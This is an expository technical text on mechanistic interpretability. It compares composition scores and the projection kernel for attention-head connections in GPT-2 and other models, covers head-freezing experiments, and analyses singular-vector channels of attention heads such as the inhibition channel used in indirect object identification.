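Let W be the matrix of an earlier component's output weights, and R the matrix of a later component's input weights. Their product RW holds the virtual weights that connect the two directly. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of attention heads in which one head is in an earlier layer than the other, and RW has 768 × 768 entries for each pair. To compare pairs, researchers reduce each product to a single number. They disagree about which number to use, and the choice changes which pairs look most strongly connected.

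### The composition score

The Frobenius norm of a matrix A, with the symbol ‖A‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It also equals the square root of the sum of its squared singular values. The composition score of a writer and a reader is

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖).

Elhage and colleagues introduced the score for pairs of heads. Wang extended it to neurons, the embedding and the unembedding, and called it the coupling coefficient. For an earlier head, W is W_OV. When the later component is a head, R is W_QK to measure what its keys receive, the transpose of W_QK for its queries, and W_OV for its values.

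For two neurons, R is a single row and W a single column, so C is the absolute value of the cosine between them. In the earlier four-dimensional example, the writer along (1, 1, 0, 0) has a score of 0 with the reader along (1, −1, 0, 0) and ½ with the reader along (1, 0, 1, 0).

The singular value decomposition shows what the score measures when the matrices have higher rank. Write

R = Σ_k σ_k u_k v_kᵀ and W = Σ_ℓ s_ℓ a_ℓ b_ℓᵀ,

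so that the v_k are the reader's input directions and the a_ℓ are the writer's output directions. Multiplying the two sums gives

RW = Σ_k,ℓ σ_k s_ℓ (v_k · a_ℓ) u_k b_ℓᵀ.

The matrices u_k b_ℓᵀ all have norm 1 and are orthogonal to one another if we treat each as one long vector. By Pythagoras's theorem, ‖RW‖² is therefore the sum of the squared coefficients. Because v_k and a_ℓ have length 1, their dot product is the cosine of the angle θ_kℓ between them. Dividing by ‖R‖² = Σσ_k² and ‖W‖² = Σs_ℓ² gives

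C² = Σ_k,ℓ p_k q_ℓ cos² θ_kℓ,

where p_k is the share of the reader's squared weight that belongs to direction k, and q_ℓ is the corresponding share for the writer. The shares on each side add up to 1, so C² is a weighted average of squared cosines and C lies between 0 and 1. It is high when the directions along which the writer is strongest are close to those to which the reader responds most.

The formula also gives the chance level for C. The squared cosines between a unit vector and the d axes of an orthonormal basis add up to 1, so the squared cosine between two random directions averages 1/d. If we rotate the writer's directions at random, every cos² θ_kℓ averages 1/d, and so does their weighted average C², whatever the singular values are. In GPT-2 small, d is 768, so C² averages 1/768, which corresponds to a C of about 0.036.

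Most heads cannot reach a C of 1, which requires both matrices to have rank one and their directions to coincide. Two heads that use exactly the same 64-dimensional subspace with equal strength in every direction score only 1/8. A C of 0.1 can therefore be a strong connection between two heads, though it is a weak one between two neurons. A reader and a writer that both use all 768 dimensions with equal strength score exactly the chance level, although the reader picks up everything the writer adds. Wang accepts this because the score is meant to detect selective alignment, and such a pair has none.

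### Principal angles and the projection kernel

A second approach ignores strengths and compares only the subspaces. For two subspaces S and S′ of the same dimension m, the first principal angle is the smallest angle between a vector in S and a vector in S′. The second is the smallest angle between vectors orthogonal to the pair already chosen, and so on until there are m angles. If the columns of matrices U and U′ are orthonormal bases of S and S′, the singular values of UᵀU′ are the cosines of the principal angles.

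For example, the plane spanned by (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1) and the plane spanned by (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) share the direction (1, 0, 0), so their first principal angle is 0. The remaining directions, (0, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 0), are 45 degrees apart.

The projection kernel adds up the squared cosines:

PK(S, S′) = cos² θ₁ + cos² θ₂ + … + cos² θ_m.

PK ranges from 0 for orthogonal subspaces to m for identical ones, and equals 1 + ½ = 1.5 for the two planes. If the subspaces are spanned by axes of the same orthonormal basis, PK is the number of axes they share. More generally, if a vector points in a random direction in S, PK/m is the average fraction of its squared length that lies in S′.

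Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, apply the projection kernel (PK) to the column space of one head's W_O and the row space of a later head's W_Q, W_K or W_V. They also show that the composition score of two projection matrices of rank m is √PK/m. Because a projection matrix has singular values of 1 in its subspace and 0 elsewhere, the projection kernel is a rescaled composition score with all differences in strength removed.

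Its chance value follows from the same argument as before. PK is the sum of the squared cosines between every basis vector of S and every basis vector of S′. For two random 64-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional stream, there are 64 × 64 such cosines, each with an average square of 1/768, so the expected total is

64 × 64 / 768 ≈ 5.3

out of a possible 64. Yamagiwa and colleagues also derive the variance, which gives a standard deviation of only about 0.11. A PK of 6 looks tiny next to 64, but it is about six standard deviations above chance.

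Two random subspaces of this size almost certainly share only the zero vector, but on average about a twelfth of the squared length of what one head writes still lies in the subspace the other head reads. So when Elhage and colleagues write that heads can "write to completely disjoint subspaces and not interact", "disjoint" has to mean orthogonal. Orthogonal subspaces make both PK and C exactly zero.

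### Should strong directions count for more?

The two measures can give opposite results. Suppose a writer in a four-dimensional stream has strength 10 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second. Reader A has strength 10 along the first coordinate and 1 along the third. Reader B has strength 10 along the second coordinate and 1 along the first.

| | Projection kernel (chance 1, maximum 2) | Composition score (chance about 0.5, maximum 1) |
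|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 1 | 0.99 |
| Reader B | 2 | 0.14 |

Reader B uses the same plane as the writer, so its projection kernel is at the maximum. But within that plane, it responds most strongly to the direction in which the writer is weakest, so its composition score is well below chance. For reader A, the projection kernel is at chance and the composition score is nearly perfect.

Yamagiwa and colleagues regard the weighting as a defect because a few directions with large singular values can dominate the composition score and hide how much the two subspaces overlap as a whole. Wang regards singular values as channel strengths, which a measure of communication should include. A reader that barely responds to a direction receives little from it, even if the direction lies within its read subspace. For the same reason, Wang takes the reader's key directions from W_QK instead of W_K. The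 singular values of W_QK depend on both the key and the query weights, so a key direction that no query direction matches gets almost no weight.

In GPT-2 small, the composition score and the projection kernel broadly agree over all 9,504 pairs. Yamagiwa and colleagues report rank correlations of 0.885 for queries, 0.844 for keys and 0.866 for values. Among pairs in the top 3 per cent on either measure, the correlations drop to −0.251, −0.110 and 0.186. Part of this drop comes from the selection, because a pair in the top 3 per cent on only one measure is by definition lower on the other. A group made up largely of such pairs will show a weak or negative correlation even if the measures are closely related. The scatter plots are more direct evidence of disagreement, because many pairs that only the composition score ranks in the top 3 per cent have a small projection kernel. This disagreement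 matters in practice because analysts usually look only at the strongest connections.

Yamagiwa and colleagues compared the rankings using heads whose function was already known. They labelled 36 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, mostly using labels from earlier work on indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They then ranked all pairs by each measure and checked how early the labelled heads appeared. The figures below are areas under the precision–recall curve, averaged over queries, keys and values. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking of GPT-2 small's heads roughly 0.25.

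| | GPT-2 small | BLOOM-560M | Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composition score from W_QK and W_OV | 0.265 | 0.141 | 0.190 |
| Composition score from the two facing matrices only | 0.303 | 0.224 | 0.222 |
| Projection kernel | 0.395 | 0.268 | 0.251 |

The projection kernel did best in all three models, but only part of the improvement can come from dropping the singular values. The middle row gives the composition score computed directly from, for example, W_O and W_Q, without the earlier head's W_V and the later head's W_K. Leaving out the extra matrices alone accounts for about 30 to 65 per cent of the improvement. For value composition in GPT-2 small, two other similarity measures beat both the projection kernel and the composition score. The labels also favour heads that matter for one task, so an unlabelled pair near the top of a ranking may be a mistake or may serve a task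 that nobody has yet traced.

Yamagiwa and colleagues make two further objections to the composition score. First, it changes substantially when an analyst preprocesses the weights, for example by folding layer normalisation into them. That is a reason to choose the right preprocessing, and Wang computes every score on weights with the normalisation folded in. Second, inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between W and R changes the score but leaves RW the same. The projection kernel has the same weakness, because stretching the stream also changes the angles between subspaces, though rotating the stream changes neither measure.

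A signal's size depends on the writer's inputs as well as on the weights. If those inputs varied equally in all directions, ‖RW‖² would be proportional to the average squared size of what the reader receives, but real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. In the example above, suppose the input direction that feeds the writer's weaker output varies 100 times as much as the one that feeds its stronger output. The writer's output then varies ten times as much along the second coordinate as along the first. Recomputing C with these sizes gives 0.10 for reader A and 0.99 for reader B, the reverse of the earlier result.

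Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, use a measure that accounts for such variation. They apply PCA to the activations entering an attention layer, then multiply each head's W_OV by the principal directions, each scaled by how much the data vary along it. The result is a matrix M, from which they compute MᵀM to describe what the head reads and MMᵀ to describe what it writes. They compare two heads by flattening the corresponding matrices into vectors and taking the cosine between them. Unlike the composition score, this measure gives two heads with identical matrices a score of 1 whatever their rank.

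Bushnaq and colleagues applied the measure to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Several heads in its second attention layer attend to the previous token, and the researchers wanted to know whether these heads move the same information. The heads' read subspaces were about as similar to each other as random ones with the same data weighting, or slightly less similar. Their write subspaces were about as similar to each other as random ones, or slightly more similar. The researchers call these effects very weak and tentatively conclude that each head carries a different part of the previous token's information.

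This method compares readers with readers and writers with writers, so it shows whether two heads do similar jobs but not whether one head reads what another wrote. The result also depends on the chosen text, so it does not describe the weights alone. That dependence can be useful, since Bushnaq and colleagues could restrict the data to tokens where a particular attention behaviour was active.

### A census of every pair

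Wang computed the composition score for every possible connection in seven models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The calculation can use matrices as wide as a single head instead of forming a 768 × 768 product. It takes 15 seconds for GPT-2 small on one consumer graphics card.

For each pair of heads, Wang compared C² with the values that random rotations of one side would produce. Those values have a mean of 1/d, and an exact formula gives their variance. The table lists the percentage of pairs whose C² is at least two standard deviations above that mean, followed by the percentage at least two below.

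| | Keys | Queries | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, untrained | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 |
| GPT-2 small | 55 / 34 | 61 / 27 | 25 / 65 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 84 / 4 | 50 / 10 | 31 / 50 |
| Pythia-160m, step 0 | 3 / 2 | 3 / 2 | 3 / 2 |
| Pythia-160m, step 1,000 | 61 / 0 | 73 / 0 | 15 / 7 |
| Pythia-160m, step 4,000 | 48 / 17 | 66 / 8 | 22 / 45 |
| Pythia-160m, step 143,000 (final) | 50 / 27 | 65 / 16 | 21 / 63 |

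Almost all pairs are near chance before training, when heads have random orientations, but most are far from it afterwards. In GPT-2 small, 55 per cent of pairs are above chance for keys and 34 per cent below, while for values 25 per cent are above and 65 per cent below. In all seven models, more pairs are above chance than below it for keys and queries, and the reverse is true for values. Wang calls pairs below chance "avoidant" and leaves open why they are so common for values. It may be that it is rarely useful for later heads to copy again what an earlier head has already moved, but the census does not test this.

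Coupling develops before avoidance. By step 1,000 of training, most of Pythia-160m's pairs are above chance for keys and queries, and almost none are below. Avoidance for keys and queries appears between steps 1,000 and 4,000. For values, it has just begun by step 1,000 and grows until the end of training. The larger Pythia-2.8B follows the same order. Its share of value pairs below chance rises from zero at step 1,000 to 9 per cent at step 4,000 and 50 per cent in the final model.

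A score above chance is weak evidence that two particular heads work together. If training leads most heads to use the same part of the stream, nearly all of them will overlap more than random subspaces do. Wang uses a stricter test to identify individual connections. It compares each score with the typical score for connections of the same kind between heads the same number of layers apart, and limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5 per cent. In GPT-2 small, 1,051 of 28,512 possible connections pass this test, counting keys, queries and values separately.

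Connections that pass this test link 6 per cent of head pairs in neighbouring layers, compared with 11 to 14 per cent of pairs seven or more layers apart. Wang concludes that heads communicate over long distances. Yamagiwa and colleagues also found that the composition score ranks many distant pairs highly, but they consider this a weakness of the score, because the projection kernel gives a clearer picture of information moving from layer to layer. Testing whether the distant connections matter requires intervening in the running model, because the weights alone can't show this.

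### Removing a community of heads

Wang tested the map on induction. An algorithm that looks for densely linked groups divided GPT-2 small's connected heads into five communities. One community of 30 heads contained all five heads that attend most strongly in the pattern induction requires. Wang had identified those five heads from their behaviour, while the communities came only from the weights. The five heads stayed together in all ten runs of the algorithm with different random seeds.

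The test text was a block of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy of it. A model can predict the copy only from the first block, so the drop in loss from the first block to the second measures how well it copies. Wang then froze each selected head by replacing the average of values it computes with the mean of that average over many inputs. A frozen head still adds a vector to the stream, but the vector no longer depends on the input.

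| Frozen heads in GPT-2 small | Number | Share of the copying gain lost | Median for matched random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole community | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% |
| Five induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% |
| Community without the induction heads | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% |
| Community without the induction heads and the main previous-token head | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% |
| The main previous-token head alone | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% |

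The random heads matched each set in the number of heads per layer. Freezing the whole community also raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.51 nats, so it damaged more than copying, but this increase was far smaller than the 12.4 nats of copying gain that could be lost.

The 94.7 per cent loss is less informative than it looks, because Wang chose this community for containing the induction heads, and removing those alone already causes a 60.8 per cent loss. The third row is a better test of the map, showing that the other 25 heads matter greatly to copying, though few of them would stand out in a search for induction heads. This may be because the previous-token head and the other 24 heads can compensate for each other, since freezing either set alone has a modest effect (last two rows) but freezing both causes a 72.9 per cent loss. The 13.5 per cent loss on its own is not clearly above chance,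 since freezing one of the five random sets of that size caused a 36.1 per cent loss.

GPT-2 medium shows such backup most clearly. Freezing its five induction heads removed only 4.7 per cent of the gain, but freezing their community of 47 heads removed 93.4 per cent, against 2.0 per cent for random heads. In GPT-Neo, freezing random heads removed between 63 and 97 per cent of the gain, so the test is uninformative about its community. In Pythia-2.8B, the community includes 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, which is too many to identify a circuit. The community is still distinct from the rest of the model, because freezing 443 heads from outside it removed just 2.9 per cent of the gain.

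### Possible channels and actual traffic

Wang describes the map as one of "potential connectivity, not traffic". A high score for values means a head would pick up another head's output if it attended to a position containing that output. The attention weights depend on the input, and the head may rarely attend there. The score also does not reflect the size of the writer's output, because dividing by ‖W‖ removes its scale. A writer with half the score of another but ten times the output can send the reader five times as much.

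A study of grokking shows that alignment alone reveals little about what a network computes. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and learns to handle new ones only much later. In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, Mehendale and Chopra (2026) trained a one-layer transformer with a stream of width 128 to add numbers modulo 97. They compared the 11 strongest directions that the attention layer writes with the 11 strongest that the MLP reads. This method falls between the two measures above, since it uses singular values to choose the directions but then weights them equally. The mean cosine of the principal angles was 0.923, compared with 0.248 for random subspaces. Both figures average plain cosines, so they are higher than averages of squared cosines would be.

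The directions the MLP writes were close to those the unembedding reads, with a mean cosine of 0.885. The MLP's own read and write directions were much less aligned, with a mean cosine of 0.330. The model therefore seems to pass information from attention to the MLP, and from the MLP to the output, through two largely separate sets of directions.

Seven other runs memorised the training examples but never grokked. Their attention and MLP were just as strongly aligned, at 0.839 to 0.947 depending on the training settings. These networks had the same connection as the successful ones but did not use it to compute a general solution.

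Two heads can also communicate despite a low score, since only a score of exactly zero rules out a direct connection. Yamagiwa and colleagues point to links that earlier experiments had found in the indirect-object circuit of GPT-2 small, including some from heads that detect a repeated name to the keys of heads that steer attention away from that name. The projection kernel for these links is small, and they are not among the 30 strongest connections of each type.

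Wang checked some of the map's connections between neurons against activity on real text. GPT-2 small has about 623 million pairs of neurons in which one neuron is in an earlier layer than the other. If their directions were random, the largest absolute cosine among these pairs would be about 0.22. In the trained model, 2,066 pairs exceed 0.5, and the highest reaches 0.89. On ordinary text, the activations of these 2,066 pairs had a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. This correlation does not prove that one neuron drives the other, because both may respond to the same earlier component.

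Wang found stronger evidence by freezing the neurons that connect most strongly to the five induction heads. Freezing the top 100 made almost no difference to copying. Freezing the top 1,000, which is 2.7 per cent of the model's neurons, removed 19.5 per cent of the copying gain, while freezing random neurons from the same layers removed 0.1 per cent.

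## Splitting an attention head into one-dimensional channels

A strong connection between two heads may use only one of the 64 directions the earlier head can write along. If so, it barely changes the composition score for the whole head. The SVD splits a head into pieces with one direction each, so researchers can score each piece separately.

### Up to 64 channels per head

The SVD writes a head's two combined matrices as

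W_OV = Σ_n ω_n o_n v_nᵀ and W_QK = Σ_n λ_n q_n k_nᵀ,

where each sum has at most 64 terms. A term of W_OV is a channel that reads along v_n at the position the head attends to and writes along o_n at the current position, scaled by the strength ω_n and the attention weight.

A term of W_QK also pairs two directions, but both of them read from the stream. The direction q_n reads the current position, and k_n reads the position that the head might attend to. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, compare the pair to a lock and key. Its contribution to the attention score is

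λ_n (q_n · x_i)(k_n · x_j) / √64,

which is large only if both dot products are. With λ_n = 2 and dot products of 3 and 4, the pair adds 24/8 = 3 to the score. That multiplies the attention weight of position j, relative to the other positions, by e³, or about 20. If either dot product is zero, the pair adds nothing.

A high composition score in one channel may barely raise the score of the whole head, because the squared score of a writing head is a weighted average of its channels' squared scores. Each channel's weight is its share of the head's squared singular values. Suppose a head has 64 equally strong channels. With some later reader, 63 of them score 0.036, the chance level, and one scores 0.2. The whole head then scores 0.044. In a trained model, where most pairs of heads score well above or below chance, such a small increase would not stand out.

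### The inhibition channel in GPT-2 small

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, developed this method on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, because earlier work had already established which heads take part. In the earlier example, where "John" occurs twice and the answer is "Mary", three kinds of head matter:

1. A duplicate-token head, 3.0 (layer 3, head 0), attends from the second "John" to the first and writes a signal that the name is a repeat.
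2. Four inhibition heads, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, pick up this signal through their values and write another signal at the last position.
3. A mover head, 9.9, copies the name it attends to. The inhibition signal enters its queries and lowers its attention to "John", so it copies "Mary".

When Merullo and colleagues computed composition scores for whole heads, pairs known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs. The connections stood out once the researchers split the earlier head into its channels, which they number from zero in order of strength. Channel 8.6.2, the third strongest in head 8.6, had a score with the mover head five standard deviations above the average for head 8.6's 64 channels. If those scores were normally distributed, the highest would typically be a little over two standard deviations above average. One channel also dominated in each of the other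 inhibition heads. The duplicate-token head had two dominant channels, 3.0.1 and 3.0.2. On long sequences of random tokens, these two directions separated repeated tokens from new ones quite well.

The researchers then edited the weights to test whether the model uses these channels. They set one singular value to zero, rebuilt the head's matrices from the remaining 63 terms, and ran the model on the name task. They measured the inhibition score, which is the mover head's attention to "Mary" minus its attention to the first "John" and ranges from −1 to 1. Removing the channel with the highest composition score generally reduced the inhibition score by 7 to 14 per cent, except in head 7.3, where it made little difference. Effects of this size are plausible for one channel because the other three inhibition heads still worked normally.

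A second edit removed everything except one channel from each inhibition head. The average inhibition score fell from 0.7 to 0.3 when the researchers kept the channels with the highest composition scores, and to 0.04 when they kept those with the largest singular values. A channel's singular value is therefore a poor guide to its role in this task. The channels with the highest composition scores carry a large part of the signal, but not all of it.

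To test what the signal means, Merullo and colleagues replaced the whole output of head 8.10 with a multiple of channel 8.10.1's output direction on 200 prompts, half with the repeated name first and half with it second. Multiples of one sign steered the mover head's attention away from the first name, and multiples of the other sign steered it away from the second, regardless of which name was repeated. Random heads and channels with other functions did not have this effect. The channel therefore carries a position in the list of names, whatever the names are. Since the replacement came from the weights alone and contained no information about the prompt, the mover head's keys must already distinguish the first name from the second. Exchanging the inhibition subspaces between prompts also changed the model's predictions, though somewhat less than exchanging a direction optimised for that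 purpose.

Pythia-160m has a similar mechanism. The researchers found one inhibition head there, 6.6, and again a single channel, 6.6.2, accounted for most of its effect. Adding the trained channel's matrix to earlier checkpoints strengthened inhibition, and subtracting it weakened inhibition.

### An index for items in a list

On ordinary web text, the inhibition heads are most active in lists, where they attend from a comma to earlier items. Merullo and colleagues therefore built a task with longer lists. The first sentence of each prompt names several objects to buy. The second gives the order of purchase but stops before the last object, which the model has to supply. They wrote 250 prompts for each number of objects from 3 to 20.

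With more than two objects, scaling a single inhibition channel could move the mover head's attention only to the first or last object. The researchers therefore varied three channels together, in steps of 10 from −100 to 100 along each axis, and recorded which object the mover head attended to most at each of the 9,261 points. (They list the channels as 7.9.6, 8.6.2 and 8.6.10. The last is probably a misprint for 8.10.1, since head 7.3 is the only inhibition head they say they left out.) The three-dimensional space divided into regions, one for each position in the list. The first and last objects had large regions, and each additional object added a wedge between them. At around nine or ten objects, the wedges became small and began to break up.

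The researchers used this map to improve the model's answers by setting the three channels, for each prompt, to a point in the region for the correct object. Accuracy with three objects rose from 64 to 86 per cent, and with eight objects it reached about 51 per cent, roughly what the unmodified model achieves with four. The intervention requires knowing where the correct answer is, so the model can't use it to solve the task on its own. But it shows that the later layers can retrieve the right object if they receive the right signal, and that part of the model's difficulty is producing that signal.

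The link between crowded regions and errors on long lists is less certain. That the space runs out near ten objects was judged by eye from the map, and other mechanisms may fail at similar lengths. Larger models also get worse as lists grow, but more slowly. Pythia-6.9B performs well up to about ten objects, and Merullo and colleagues leave open whether it uses the same mechanism.

### Connections that need many channels

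The method failed on the one example of key composition that Merullo and colleagues tried. No single channel of the previous-token head 4.11 stood out in its connection to the keys of the induction head 5.5. Yet in Wang's analysis, 4.11 had the highest whole-head scores with the induction heads' keys.

A likely reason is that the connections carry different amounts of information. One direction is enough to indicate whether a token is a repeat, or whether to avoid the first name or the second. A previous-token head has to pass on which of 50,257 tokens came before, which takes many directions. If the connection uses most of the head's channels about equally, the whole-head score is high but no channel is an outlier. Channel scores are therefore suited to connections that use few directions, and whole-head scores to connections that use many.

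Channel scores can also suggest where to look for unknown connections. Merullo and colleagues compared the best channel of every earlier head with the mover head's queries, and the highest score went to channel 8.3.0, which nobody had linked to copying. Finding out what head 8.3 does required running the model as well as comparing weights. The head attends to words that would fit the current context. At a verb such as "reading", it gave about 35 per cent of its attention to a suitable noun such as "book" and about 5 per cent to an unsuitable one. Adding the channel's output to the stream raised the mover head's attention to the same words, but only from 9 to 12 per cent on average and not consistently, so its effect on the mover head is still unclear.

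### Several functions in one head

If each channel can carry its own signal, one head can do several jobs. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) looked for the important channels by learning a number between 0 and 1 for each singular direction of GPT-2 small's heads and MLP layers. They trained these numbers to keep as few directions as possible while preserving the model's predictions. On the name task, keeping about 9 per cent of the directions gave 70 per cent accuracy, compared with 79 per cent for the full model. The selected directions preserved the predictions better than an equal number of the strongest directions or of random ones. The method was less successful on a task that requires predicting a value larger than a number in the prompt, where it kept about 5 per cent of the directions and had an exact-match rate of 33 per cent.

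Ahmad and colleagues then examined head 9.6, another mover head. Its strongest direction responds 20 to 25 times as strongly to the first token of a text as to later tokens. The seventh gives positive values to names and negative values to action words such as "went" and "gave". The 28th also responds to names, often more strongly to a first mention than to a later one. The last two may not be separate functions, since both respond strongly to names, and the researchers interpreted all three directions using prompts for a single task.

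Cho and colleagues extended the approach to newer models and had a language model write the descriptions. In Llama 3.2-1B, the second-strongest query–key pair of head 25 in layer 11 links words for festivals with words for months and holidays. The head attends from "pumpkin" to an earlier "Halloween", and setting the pair's singular value to zero disrupted this attention. Other directions in the same head respond to different things, such as phrases that give a location.

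The descriptions are weak evidence that a direction is meaningful, because earlier studies found that automatic methods produce plausible descriptions even for random directions. Cho and colleagues therefore rely on the edited singular values instead. Many singular directions received an interpretation score of zero, which may mean that they have no simple meaning or that the method could not capture it.

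### Why singular vectors might match features

There is no obvious reason why singular vectors should correspond to features. Any matrix of rank 64 can be written as a sum of 64 rank-one matrices in infinitely many ways, and the SVD is the one in which the directions on each side are orthogonal. A model that represents more features than it has dimensions can't make all of them orthogonal. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption of a match "lacks formal justification".

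In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) studied the question in a small model whose features they could observe directly. The model represents 20 features in 10 dimensions. Each feature has a learned direction, and a token is the sum of its features' directions, each multiplied by that feature's strength. The model has to recover the strengths from this sum. The researchers added an attention head with a second task, attending to a token that contains feature B when the query token contains feature A.

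Without the head, the features formed ten pairs pointing in opposite directions, one pair along each dimension. With the head, W_QK had a single large singular value, whose query-side singular vector pointed along A and whose key-side vector pointed along B. A and B also became orthogonal to all the other features, which shared the remaining eight dimensions. In a larger model with 100 features in 50 dimensions, the head had to match 20 pairs. All 40 features in these pairs aligned with singular vectors, and the singular values followed the strengths the researchers had assigned to the pairs.

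A theorem describes the case of one pair. Let x₁, x₂ and so on be the feature directions that occur in query tokens, and y₁, y₂ and so on those in key tokens. Define

Σ_X = x₁x₁ᵀ + x₂x₂ᵀ + …,

and Σ_Y in the same way. If the head learns to attend when x₁ and y₁ are present, W_QK has rank one, and its singular vectors are proportional to

Σ_X⁻¹x₁ and Σ_Y⁻¹y₁.

Franco and colleagues call these covariance-whitened features. Multiplying by the inverse matrix corrects for the overlap between x₁ and the other features. Suppose there are only two query features, x₁ = (1, 0) and x₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Then Σ_X⁻¹x₁ is (1, −0.75). Its dot product with x₁ is 1 and its dot product with x₂ is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, so it can be used to detect the first feature without any contribution from the second. In this case the singular vector is the best direction for reading the feature, but it is at an angle of 37 degrees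 to x₁, the vector that represents the feature.

The theorem proves somewhat less than it may seem to. The researchers define the head's target attention pattern using a matrix that already contains the whitened vectors, then prove that training recovers this matrix. The definition is reasonable because the matrix is also the least-squares solution for making the score 1 for the chosen pair of features and 0 for all others.

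If the features are spread evenly over all directions, Σ_X and Σ_Y are multiples of the identity matrix and the singular vectors match the features exactly. A further theorem guarantees an approximate match when the features are slightly uneven. Franco and colleagues measure unevenness on a scale where 0 means perfectly even, and the guarantee holds up to about 0.2 if both sets of features are equally uneven. Using feature directions that a separate network had learned from GPT-2 small's activations, they estimated values of 10 to 55, depending on the layer, so the guarantee does not cover that model.

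They also tested uneven features in the small model by stretching all the feature directions along one random axis and then training only the head. Even with unevenness close to the highest value in GPT-2, the average cosine between a feature and its closest singular vector stayed above 0.75. The baseline is high, though, because even a random direction in ten dimensions has a cosine of about 0.6 with the closest of ten orthogonal vectors. Correcting for the whitening brought the singular vectors considerably closer to the features.

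The orthogonality has a separate cause, which is that overlapping features are harder to recover from a token, so training penalises overlap. Franco and colleagues prove that if one pair already matches the strongest singular vectors, a second pair will become orthogonal to it, provided this does not make the attention less accurate. In a training run with four pairs, the strongest singular vector settled by about step 1,500. The second moved until about step 4,000, and then its feature shifted abruptly. So the head and the features adapt to each other. The study covers only a single head, whereas in a language model many heads and neurons read the same features, and it may be impossible to arrange the features to suit all of them.

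Alignment also depends on the singular values being different. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are orthogonal, y₁ and y₂ are too, and a head matches both pairs with equal strength, so that W_QK = x₁y₁ᵀ + x₂y₂ᵀ. This matrix is also equal to

½(x₁ + x₂)(y₁ + y₂)ᵀ + ½(x₁ − x₂)(y₁ − y₂)ᵀ.

An SVD may return either version, and the second mixes the features. When the singular values are nearly equal, a small change in the weights can turn one version into the other. The small-model experiments largely avoided this problem because the researchers gave each pair a different strength. For real heads, it is safer to interpret the plane spanned by channels of similar strength than the individual channels.

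A head may need to match more pairs of features than it has dimensions. When Franco and colleagues gave a five-dimensional head up to ten pairs, the most important pairs kept their own singular vectors. The rest shared the weakest, so the head could match a feature from one pair with a feature from another.

### Few channels account for each attention score

In a real model, nobody knows the feature directions in advance, so Franco and colleagues tested a consequence of alignment. If a head attends to a token because of a few features, a few channels should account for the attention score. They call this sparse attention decomposition. The softmax function depends only on differences between scores, so they subtracted the average score of the other tokens from the score of the attended token and split the difference into the contributions of the 64 channels.

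They examined heads that take part in the name task. In Pythia-160M, one to four channels were typically enough to reach the full difference, and this number fell during training. In GPT-2 small, most heads also needed few channels over 128 prompts. The channels that contributed most were often among those with the smallest singular values, so the result is not simply due to a few channels with large singular values.

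The count can be misleadingly low because contributions with opposite signs cancel. If four channels contribute 5, 1, −2 and −2, the total is 2, and the first channel alone exceeds it. The researchers also used a measure that accounts for the size of all 64 contributions. The contributions became sparser by this measure too as Pythia trained, but not when the researchers replaced the singular vectors with randomly rotated ones and kept the singular values. This is the strongest evidence that the singular directions of real heads are special, but it does not show that each direction corresponds to a concept. The contributions were also much less sparse in some heads than in others.

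Merullo and colleagues did not attempt query or key composition scores for models with rotary position encoding, where the query–key matrix changes with the distance between tokens. But the sparsity also appeared in Pythia, which uses rotary encoding. In a version of the small model with rotary encoding, features still aligned with the singular vectors of the query–key matrix for distance zero.

### Features spread over several heads

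Splitting each head separately can't recover a function that several heads perform together. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, looked for such functions by training a replacement for each attention layer. In Pythia-160M, the replacement for a layer's 12 heads has about 6,000 units. Each unit reads its values from one direction and writes to one direction, and only 64 units are active at any token.

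The researchers then calculated how much of each unit's output came from each original head. For about half of the units, a single head accounted for more than 90 per cent. About a quarter needed two heads to reach that level, and the rest needed three or more. (This breakdown is from the paper's appendix and conflicts with the main text, which says about 25 per cent of the units involve several heads.) One unit performs induction only for the word "you", and its output comes almost equally from heads 5.0 and 5.7, so an SVD of either head alone would find at most part of this function.

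These figures depend on the replacement as well as on the original model. Heads 5.0 and 5.7 both perform induction, and restricting a method to a few units at a time favours merging two similar contributions into one unit. The figures are therefore a reason to check neighbouring heads before treating a channel as a complete function, but they do not directly count the model's own features.

He et al. could reduce the values and outputs to one dimension but not the queries and keys. Giving the units fewer than 64 query and key dimensions made the replacement much less accurate, so groups of units share a full set. They suggest that some functions need many dimensions to decide where to attend, including induction, which has to match many possible previous tokens. This fits the failure to find a single key channel for induction. It is also compatible with sparse attention decomposition, since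 a head can use a few channels for each pair of tokens but different ones for different pairs.

### Unused rank

Some channels in a head may have no effect on real text, even if their singular values are large. If every token has the same dot product with k_n, the channel adds the same amount to the scores of all positions, and the softmax cancels it. With rotary encoding, the cancellation is incomplete, and the channel can still make the head attend more to certain distances, regardless of the tokens' content.

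In *SVD-Attention*, Sanyal, Chen and colleagues (2026) rank the channels of W_QK by the singular value multiplied by how much the dot products with q_n and with k_n vary between tokens, then delete the lowest-ranked ones without retraining. They kept an average of 29 of the 64 channels per head in the last four layers of RoBERTa-base, a 12-layer model that answers questions about a text. The model's F1 score, which measures the overlap between predicted and correct answers on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 83.01 to 82.85.

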